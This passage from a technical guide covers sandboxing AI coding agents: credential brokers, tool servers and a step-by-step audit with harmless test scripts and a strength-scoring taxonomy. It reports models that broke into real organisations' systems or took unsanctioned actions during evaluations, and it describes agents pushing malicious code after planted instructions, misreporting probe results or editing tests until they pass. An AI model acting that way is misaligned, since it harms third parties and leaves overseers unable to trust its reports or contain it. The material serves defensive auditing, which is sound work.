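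Operators should also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen node identity. Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata* advises giving nodes a service account with minimal permissions instead of the default one. An older Google feature, metadata concealment, hid some of the node's credentials from pods but left its service account exposed.

### Stored keys, short-lived tokens and brokers

The least secure way to let Ines's agent push a branch is to put her Git token inside the sandbox. Any process there, including a malicious package's install script, can read the token, print it or send it to a permitted server. A separate kernel does little to prevent this. Cohen and Fogel point out that a microVM with AWS credentials mounted inside it is hardly safer than a container with the same credentials.

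A short-lived, narrowly scoped token is better. If it can write only to the invoicing repository and expires after an hour, a thief can't use it on Ines's other projects or use it at all the next day. But an hour is plenty of time for an automated attack, and if the job runs longer than that, another program has to renew the token.

Workload identity gives a pod its own cloud identity in place of the node's, and issues tokens of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*, when a program in the pod requests a token from the usual metadata address, a Google program on the node intercepts the request. The Google program obtains a signed statement of the pod's service account from the cluster's control plane and exchanges it for a Google Cloud token that normally lasts an hour. The token's permissions depend on the rights granted to that service account.

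A hostile process in the pod can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so the time limit mainly restricts access after the pod is gone. The identity may also cover more pods than the operator expects. If two clusters in the same Google Cloud project use the same names for a namespace and service account, Google treats their pods as one identity. A hosted service that gives each customer a cluster but reuses those names could accidentally give one customer access to another's cloud data.

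A credential broker keeps the secret outside the sandbox and uses it on the agent's behalf. LangChain's *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, which promotes the company's own broker, makes a good case that an agent needs the access a credential gives but doesn't need to hold the credential itself.

#### One Git push through a broker

Suppose Ines's company keeps its code on GitHub, and her agent runs in Docker Sandboxes on her laptop. Docker describes a broker that would handle a push over HTTPS roughly like this:

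1. Ines stores a GitHub token in the laptop's keychain and assigns it to this sandbox. Otherwise Docker makes it available to all her sandboxes.
2. The agent runs `git push` in the microVM, where programs can see only a placeholder instead of the token.
3. The request goes to Docker's proxy on the laptop, which checks that the network policy permits GitHub.
4. The proxy matches the address to the GitHub token, fetches the token from the keychain and writes it into the request's authorization header.
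5. GitHub receives a push with a valid token and accepts it. The agent sees the result of the push but not the token.

The choice of token still matters. Docker suggests getting one from `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which is convenient because Ines has probably already logged in there. But that token may let the agent change every repository she can change. The broker also attaches it to requests to GitHub's snippet-sharing site, where the agent might be able to publish the invoicing code. Ines should create a separate token that works only for the invoicing repository, so that GitHub rejects requests for anything else.

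The broker's storage needs protection too. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker keeps the secrets in a file that any process running under Ines's account can read. If she also uses Claude Code or Codex outside the microVM, their default rules would let commands read that file.

#### Cowork and Hawk

Like a credential broker, Anthropic's Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent runs, in the laptop's keychain. The virtual machine receives a short-lived token with narrower rights for that session, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. An attacker who steals the token through a malicious file gets much less access than the user's full login would give.

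In Hawk, the runner (the agent program outside the sandbox) calls the model, but METR doesn't give it the model provider's key. Instead, the runner sends its requests through a gateway, using a short-lived token that belongs to the person who started the test. The sandbox has neither the key nor the gateway's address, and Hawk rejects any test configuration that sets an API key.

Hawk's arrangement for the model key is safer than Docker's. Docker's proxy adds the key to matching requests from the sandbox, so a malicious package could probably use Ines's account to call the model without seeing her key. In Hawk, commands have no route to the model.

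### Authority without the secret

An agent that can't read a secret can still misuse the access it grants. If a planted instruction makes Ines's agent push malicious code to the invoicing repository, the broker adds her token just as it would for a legitimate push. Anthropic warns about this combination of a permitted domain and broad credentials. The server's log may show only a successful, authorized request.

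Brokers can check more than a request's destination. METR's Hawk proxy can add a secret only to requests for particular paths, and it replaces any authorization header the agent has written. That would stop an agent from using an attacker's key in that header, but METR acknowledges that the protection is limited. A key in another header or in the URL still gets through. A permitted page that repeats the headers it receives also reveals the secret to the agent, so the rule for adding the secret should cover as few paths as possible.

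The placeholder can also leak a secret. Docker has an experimental option for services that expect a key outside the header, in which the proxy replaces every placeholder in a request with the real key. If the agent includes the placeholder in a comment on such a service, the proxy might publish the key. Docker recommends its ordinary header method wherever that works.

Some connections can't use this kind of broker. LangChain says its proxy passes database and SSH connections through unchanged, because it can add credentials only to web requests. A test that needs a real database would then need the database password inside the sandbox. It would be better to give the test a temporary database with made-up invoices, so that a stolen password would expose no real data.

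Ines could also give the agent its own GitHub account, with access to only one repository. Her colleagues could then tell its pushes from hers, and she could revoke its access without changing her own login. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and suspects the answer is a mixture. For a job this narrow, a separate identity seems clearly better.

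### Tool servers on the host

A tool server gives an agent actions, such as searching a database or opening a pull request. Most tool servers use MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools. A local tool server often runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions, and Docker advises treating it as trusted software.

This placement can improve security because the server can hold a credential that the agent never receives, and can offer the agent far fewer operations than the credential allows. Anthropic gives the example of a Git tool that passes the agent's commands to a program on the host, which adds the login. If Ines's tool offered only "push this session's branch", the agent couldn't use it to delete a repository, even if its token allowed that. This placement also avoids decrypting the agent's web traffic.

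Anthropic also had practical reasons for moving Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine broke software they depended on. Anthropic now treats the servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

The argument against running a tool server on the host is that a hostile or faulty one has all the access Ines has. If the server runs a shell command that the agent supplies, the agent is effectively outside its sandbox. Servers may also be available in jobs that don't need them. Apache Magpie warns that Claude Code doesn't isolate the tool servers in a user's personal settings from individual projects, so every project gets their tokens and tools. It recommends reviewing these servers every three months.

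Apache Magpie runs `gh` outside the sandbox so that `gh` can use its token, and blocks the agent from reading the file where the token is stored. But `gh` then has no network filter, and the project relies on a person to confirm actions that change something. Ines would also need to block the `gh` command that prints the token, or the agent could get the token without opening the file.

Running a tool server remotely keeps it away from the laptop's files, but its operator can change what it does after Ines has approved it. With a local server, she can read the code and pin the version. Either kind can return text that contains planted instructions, even if the server itself isn't malicious.

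A tool server belongs on the host if it needs a program there or if it protects a credential by offering only a few narrow actions. A server that only formats code or searches the workspace can run inside the sandbox. If a server has to stay on the host, Ines can run it in its own sandbox, with a single credential and access only to the service that accepts it.

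## How to audit a sandbox for open threat vectors

Every file rule, allowlist and credential broker described so far protects Ines only if it is running with the settings she thinks it has. An audit checks this by comparing what the job needs with what the sandbox permits on the machine where the agent will run. It has five steps:

1. List what enters the sandbox, and who trusts what leaves it.
2. Read the configuration in force, and confirm that the sandbox is on.
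3. Test each limit from inside, using harmless stand-ins for real files and secrets.
4. Record what enforces each limit.
5. Repeat the audit after every change.

### Test machines that were online by mistake

Skipping the tests has already led to real break-ins. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had done so in six runs and had then broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was offline, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environments, knew about it.

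The connection was open from the start of these runs, so Claude didn't break through any boundary. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Trying a single connection from one of those machines would probably have revealed it.

Irregular's mistake affected other customers too. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, which had also been told it was offline, exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* adds that Irregular ran the environments behind a disclosure by Meta. Companies that rent a sandbox should therefore test it themselves, however careful the supplier is.

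A sandbox can also work exactly as configured and still be too open. In a test that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the networks they could attack, but according to OpenAI it didn't explain how they could use the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. It eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions. ComplexDiscovery rightly distinguishes this from a sandbox escape. A connection test would have found nothing wrong, since AISI meant the network to be open. An auditor therefore has to know what the job needs before testing.

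### List what enters and who trusts what leaves

For Ines's bug fix, the list of what enters the sandbox includes the bug report, the repository, the date library, any web pages the agent reads, and the agent's standing instructions. It also includes mounted folders, inherited environment variables and credentials. She should write who can change each item beside it. Strangers can write the bug report, and the library's maintainers can change its install script, so either the report or the script could carry an attack.

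The list of what leaves needs a different note, which is the program or person that acts on it:

| What leaves | Who acts on it | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| The pushed branch | The build server, then colleagues | One branch in one repository |
| Changed files in the workspace | Ines's editor, Git and build tools | Source code, tests and the list of libraries |
| Requests to permitted servers | The model provider, registry and Git host | Model calls, downloads and one push |
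| Requests to local services | Tool servers, Docker and other background programs | None |

The last row is easy to forget. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* describes a case involving Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI in which a privileged service on the developer's machine could be used to run code outside the sandbox. Pillar also warns that project files there are "often executable infrastructure", so the second row deserves as much attention as the first.

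The right-hand column defines what counts as a pass in the later tests. If the agent can push to any repository on the Git host, the audit has found a gap even though the allowlist works as written.

### Read the configuration in force

A settings file is only part of a sandbox's configuration. Claude Code combines lists from the user's settings, the project's settings and any settings the employer manages. According to Anthropic, a developer can therefore add readable folders to an employer's list unless the employer sets `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`. No equivalent setting exists for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so an employer who audits only the managed file could miss an exemption that a developer added.

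The same line can also have different effects in different files. In a project's settings, an `allowRead` entry of `.` means the project folder. In the user's settings it means `~/.claude`, so copying the rule between them could leave the project unreadable. Ines doesn't have to work out the combined settings by hand, because Claude Code shows them in the Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel. Some other tools offer a similar view. For example, cplt, a sandbox for coding agents, can print the complete list of rules it gives to macOS.

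On a cluster, the operator should read the running pod's specification rather than its template, because the template may have changed since the pod started and Kubernetes fills in fields that the template omits.

#### Check that the sandbox is on

A safeguard fails open if its failure leaves access unrestricted, and fails closed if its failure stops the work. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. If a required package such as bubblewrap is missing, or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Ines could easily miss that warning at the top of a long session. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes the sandbox fail closed, so Claude Code doesn't start.

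A developer should check each project separately, because choosing a mode in the `/sandbox` panel turns the sandbox on only for the current project. To turn it on for every project, the developer has to set `sandbox.enabled` in their user settings.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that when something a sandbox needs is missing, the sandbox may fall back silently or leave environment variables unprotected. A small tool can be designed to fail closed as easily as a large one. For example, vetto, a local sandbox for coding agents, exits if it can't set up the requested boundary, and its developers say that no part of the code starts an agent without one.

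A cluster can fail open because a setting is missing, such as the RuntimeClass in a pod's specification. According to its *Changelog*, CrowdControl, a tool that starts sandboxes on Kubernetes, never chooses a RuntimeClass by default, so users have to remember to set it.

#### What an admission policy checks

Kubernetes can reject a badly configured sandbox before it starts by using an admission policy, a set of rules that the control plane applies whenever someone submits an object. Kubernetes publishes an example policy for Agent Sandbox, and the table groups the policy's rules by the threat vector each one helps to close.

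| Vector | Field | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | `runtimeClassName` | `gvisor` |
| Kernel | `nodeSelector`, `tolerations` | Google's nodes with gVisor installed |
| Kernel | `privileged` | Not true, since a privileged container can use the node's devices |
| Kernel | `capabilities` | Drop all, add none |
| Kernel | `runAsNonRoot` | True |
| Kernel | `procMount` | The default, which hides sensitive kernel information |
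| Kernel | `sysctls` | None, so the pod can't change kernel settings |
| Files | `hostPath` volumes | None |
| Other tenants | `hostPID`, `hostIPC` | Not true, so the pod can't see or signal the node's processes |
| Other tenants | `resources.limits` | A processor and memory limit on every container |
| Network | `hostNetwork` | False |
| Network | `hostPort` | None, so the pod can't take over a port on the node |
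| Credentials | `automountServiceAccountToken` | False |
| Credentials | Projected volumes | No service account tokens or pod certificates |

The policy applies the container rules to set-up and debugging containers as well as the main one, so a customer can't hide a privileged container among them. But it has no rule about outgoing traffic, so the operator still needs a separate network policy. It also doesn't cover Secrets mounted as ordinary volumes or keys in environment variables, and it doesn't require a seccomp filter or a read-only root file system.

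The operator has to install both the policy and a binding that activates it. If the binding is missing, Kubernetes accepts any sandbox. The Kubernetes project suggests testing this by submitting a sandbox without a RuntimeClass and confirming that the cluster rejects it. When a SandboxClaim creates the sandbox, the error appears in the controller's log, where the person who made the claim may not see it.

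The developers test the policy against a real Kubernetes control plane, with one valid sandbox and 17 that each break a rule. These tests are good evidence that Kubernetes rejects the wrong settings, but they run without nodes, so they can't show that a RuntimeClass called `gvisor` starts gVisor. The policy also doesn't check pods created directly rather than through Agent Sandbox, or sandboxes that were already running when the operator installed the policy. Operators outside Google's cloud will also have to adapt the two scheduling fields, which refer to Google's labels.

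### Test from inside without doing harm

The tests need three stand-ins. A marker file contains a random phrase and sits somewhere the agent shouldn't reach. A dummy secret looks like a key but grants no access. A listener is a small web server that runs on another machine the auditor owns and logs every connection. If a limit fails, the agent gets a meaningless phrase or a useless key, or contacts a harmless server.

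For Ines's laptop, a basic script could be this short:

```sh
cat ~/other-project/marker.txt
echo changed >> ~/other-project/marker.txt
printenv AUDIT_DUMMY_KEY
curl --max-time 5 "$LISTENER/proxy"
curl --max-time 5 --noproxy '*' "$LISTENER/direct"
```

The first two lines try to read and change a file in another project. The third looks for a dummy key that Ines set before she started the agent. The last two contact her listener, once through the proxy and once directly, because a proxy does little to limit programs that can ignore it.

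The auditor should first run the script outside the sandbox, where every line should succeed. Otherwise she can't tell a working network limit from a listener that is switched off. Then she has the agent run the script as one of its ordinary commands, refuses any request for approval, and checks the marker file and the listener's log from outside the sandbox. A request for approval differs from a block because it depends on a person giving the right answer every time.

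The script tests only shell commands, so Ines also needs to ask the agent to read the marker with its Read tool. If the agent can control her screen, it acts on her real desktop, outside the sandbox.

The auditor can find out which kernel handles the agent's system calls and whether it has the latest fixes. Under gVisor, for instance, `dmesg` prints gVisor's own start-up messages instead of the node's kernel log. A harmless test can't show whether the kernel would withstand an attack.

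#### Why a refusal is weak evidence

If an agent refuses a request to do something forbidden, the sandbox has not been tested, because the agent never attempted the action. The refusal is evidence about the model, and usually weak evidence.

Suppose the agent refuses in all 25 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^25, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%. At 95% confidence, the agent could therefore still obey about one such request in nine. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts on an agent with that failure rate would have about a 91% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

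The success rate of real attackers is harder to bound, because they change their wording until something works. Before Anthropic's phishing exercise, 25 refusals of a cruder prompt would not have predicted the result.

The failure may also be too rare to see. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at exactly 1 in 10,000, an auditor who read 5,000 transcripts would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing. By contrast, anyone who tried the network connection would have found it. A kernel rule normally produces the same result each time, so an auditor learns far more from testing a route once than from seeing a model refuse once, though only about that route.

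#### A tool that looks for open access

Hand-written tests find only the openings that the auditor thought of. *sandbox-probe*, a research tool from the security consultancy ControlPlane, searches more widely. It runs inside the sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it can reach. For example, it searches the disk for Unix sockets, which can give access to a privileged service such as Docker. The probe prints its report and also tries to save it, so the auditor still gets the results if the sandbox blocks writing.

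The auditor can start the probe directly in a plain container, but with a coding agent, the auditor usually has to ask the agent to run it. ControlPlane acknowledges that the probe doesn't guard against an agent that intercepts the report and rewrites it. A marker file and a listener are more reliable because Ines can check them without going through the agent. The `--fast` option skips large folders, such as those holding installed packages, so it can miss sockets inside them. It is fine for a quick check while changing settings, but the final audit should use the full search.

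Ines still has to compare the probe's report with her list to decide whether any of the access is a problem. For example, the report might show that the Git host is reachable, but her job requires that access.

### Record what enforces each limit

Two sandboxes can both block the listener for quite different reasons. One might rely on an environment variable that a program can ignore, while the other has no network device at all. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, gives auditors a scale for recording the difference. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores the strength of each limit from 0 to 4:

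| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An open network |
| 1 | A rule that the process can ignore or turn off | Proxy settings, with a direct route still open |
| 2 | A separate program that the process can't bypass but the operator can reconfigure | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel, with no way to loosen the rule during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
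| 4 | Hardware, or the absence of the resource from the sandbox | A microVM, or a key that stays with an outside broker |

The taxonomy applies this scale to seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. It also scores how finely each control can be adjusted. The first five layers roughly match the five vectors. Compute isolation corresponds to the kernel, and resource limits to part of the risk to other tenants.

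Its rule for data theft counts the threat as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2, so a high score in one layer can't make up for a low score in another. The file limit keeps the agent from reading a secret, the network limit keeps it from sending one out, and the credential limit keeps it from being given keys. A microVM that scores 4 for files but has an open network and exposes raw keys to the agent gets only a "partial" rating.

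A sandbox can meet the rule and still leak data. Cowork, with its chosen folders, allowlist and keychain, would probably have met it at the time of its leak.

#### How far to trust the published scores

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a post by the taxonomy's author, gives Claude Code a strength of 3 for both files and network. Yet the taxonomy also says that an escape hatch limits a score to 1, and Claude Code's unsandboxed retry is available by default. The likely explanation is that the taxonomy scores a product as a careful user could configure it. The 3 therefore describes a sandbox that Ines gets only after turning it on and turning the retry off.

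Most of the other scores are equally provisional. georgebuilds describes the first version as awaiting community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that nearly every score comes from documentation, not testing. It also notes that no layer covers what to do after a sandbox fails, such as replacing stolen keys.

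The project's own tool, `ast-probe`, replaces such scores with measured ones. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* tells users to prefer the tool's results where the two disagree, but that is too strong as a general rule, given the errors the project itself lists. The tool can give a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel a 0, the score for no isolation. It also doesn't measure resource limits on a Mac, can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and has nothing to measure if the sandbox contains no credentials.

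#### Adding products together

No product scores well on every layer, so the taxonomy recommends combining several and giving each layer the highest score any of them earns. In one of georgebuilds' examples, adding a local sandbox called nono to Claude Code raises the credential score from 1 to 3. The combination scores 3 on every layer except resource limits, which neither product covers.

This method assumes that the layers fail independently. But a 3 means the kernel enforces the limit, so a row of 3s on one laptop depends on one kernel. Suppose an attacker has to defeat three limits, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If they can fail only through a kernel flaw that opens all three, the chance is still 1 in 100. Red Hat's experiment with OpenShell was an example of this shared failure.

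The taxonomy partly accounts for this by rating a limit enforced inside the sandbox no stronger than the isolation around it, which rules out a 4 for files in an ordinary container. But it still allows a row of 3s, and one flaw can turn all of them to 0.

Products can also weaken each other when combined. Anthropic says Claude Code's weaker mode for containers considerably reduces its security, yet Claude Code would still score a full 3 under the highest-score method.

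It is safer to test the combination as a single system, as the taxonomy also suggests, and to note what each limit depends on. For OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine, the notes would show that the file rules and the proxy share one point of failure, the guest kernel.

### The audit of Ines's laptop and pod

Ines's laptop runs Linux. She has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, set it to fail closed, turned off the unsandboxed retry, and approved the registry and the Git host. She has left every other setting at its default.

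Her pod on the hosted service runs in gVisor and satisfies the admission policy. A network policy lets it contact only a proxy that checks host names. The pod holds a Git token that works for one repository and expires after an hour.

The scores in the table are this reference's own. They come from applying the taxonomy's scale to the products' documentation, so an auditor still has to confirm them on the real machines.

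| Vector | Enforcement | Test | Expected result | Strength | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, laptop | Bubblewrap's mounts | Read and change a marker in another project | **Read succeeds**, change fails | Reading 0, writing 3 | Private files are readable, and build files in the workspace may run later |
| Files, pod | The container's own file tree | Look for markers on the node and in a second test pod | Neither is visible | 3 | The build server may run what the agent pushes |
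| Network, laptop | No route out except the proxy | Contact the listener through the proxy and directly | The proxy asks for approval, the direct attempt fails | 2 | Every function of the registry and Git host |
| Network, pod | Network policy and proxy | The same, plus a DNS lookup and the metadata address | All fail | 2 | Every function of the permitted servers |
| Kernel, laptop | Namespaces on the laptop's kernel | Compare the kernel's version with the latest fix | The laptop's own kernel answers | 2 | One flaw exposes the laptop |
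| Kernel, pod | gVisor | Read the start-up messages | gVisor answers | 3 | A flaw in gVisor followed by one in the node's kernel |
| Other tenants, laptop | Nothing limits resources | Look for memory and process caps | **None** | 0 | A runaway test can freeze the laptop |
| Other tenants, pod | Control groups and network policy | Read the caps and contact a second test pod | Caps present, contact fails | 3 | Disk speed, bandwidth and hidden channels in shared hardware |
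| Credentials, laptop | Nothing by default | Read a dummy key file and a dummy variable | **Both are readable** | 0 | Every key file and inherited variable |
| Credentials, pod | The Git host, which limits the token | Look for a service account token, and try the Git token on a second repository | No token found, second repository refuses | 2 | An hour's access to the invoicing repository |

Several scores needed judgment. The laptop's network limit could fairly score 3, because the kernel closes every route except the proxy, or 1, because Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to bypass the proxy's hostname check. The pod's separate file tree would score 4 if it didn't depend on gVisor, which scores 3. The taxonomy's table gives short-lived tokens a 4, the same as a key that never enters the sandbox. That seems too high for a token that a malicious package can read and use for an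 hour.

Under the taxonomy's rule, the laptop only partly addresses data theft because file reading and credentials both score 0. Ines can raise both scores by blocking reads of her home folder, except for the workspace, and setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' keys from each command's environment. The setting doesn't cover every secret, and a dummy key with an unusual name may still be visible, so she should also start the agent from a terminal that has no other keys loaded. The laptop would then score 3, 2 and 2, the same as the pod, and both would count as addressing data theft.

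Both would also fail a test with an attacker's key. If Ines creates a second GitHub account to stand in for an attacker's and gives the agent its key, the agent can push the invoicing code to that account's repository. To prevent this, she needs a proxy that checks which repository each push is for.

Ines can run most of the pod's tests herself because the service runs her code, but she can't see the node or the network policy. Published accounts may not help much. The TechRadar piece tried to score the environment OpenAI's agents had escaped from and found that OpenAI's disclosure didn't name the isolation mechanism or describe the file limits. Before trusting a hosted service with valuable code, a customer could reasonably ask the provider for a completed table like this one.

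### Repeat after every change

An audit applies only to the configuration at the time of testing. Adding a tool server, mounted folder or allowlist entry changes the results, and a routine update can too. Docker's *Release notes* (2026) show that version 0.53.0 of Docker Sandboxes added access to Claude in Chrome and began automatically publishing some network ports on the user's machine. Either change could be useful to Ines but could also open a route that her last audit didn't test.

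A new model is also a reason to repeat the audit, even if no setting has changed, because it may exploit a gap that the old one did not. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

Changes outside the sandbox can also open threat vectors. Irregular now plans to recheck its test environments before each run, because someone can register a real domain that matches a fictional company's name. An allowlist can become outdated too, because a permitted service can add an upload function or change owners.

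Frequent checks are practical only if they are automatic. OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* describes an agent program that attempts several forbidden operations each time it applies its sandbox and reports whether they failed. This should catch a missing package or a broken setting, but not an agent that misreports the results. Ines could run her own script at the start of each day and have the listener alert her if anything connects. She should keep the script outside the workspace and read-only to the agent, because the agent could otherwise edit the tests until they passed.
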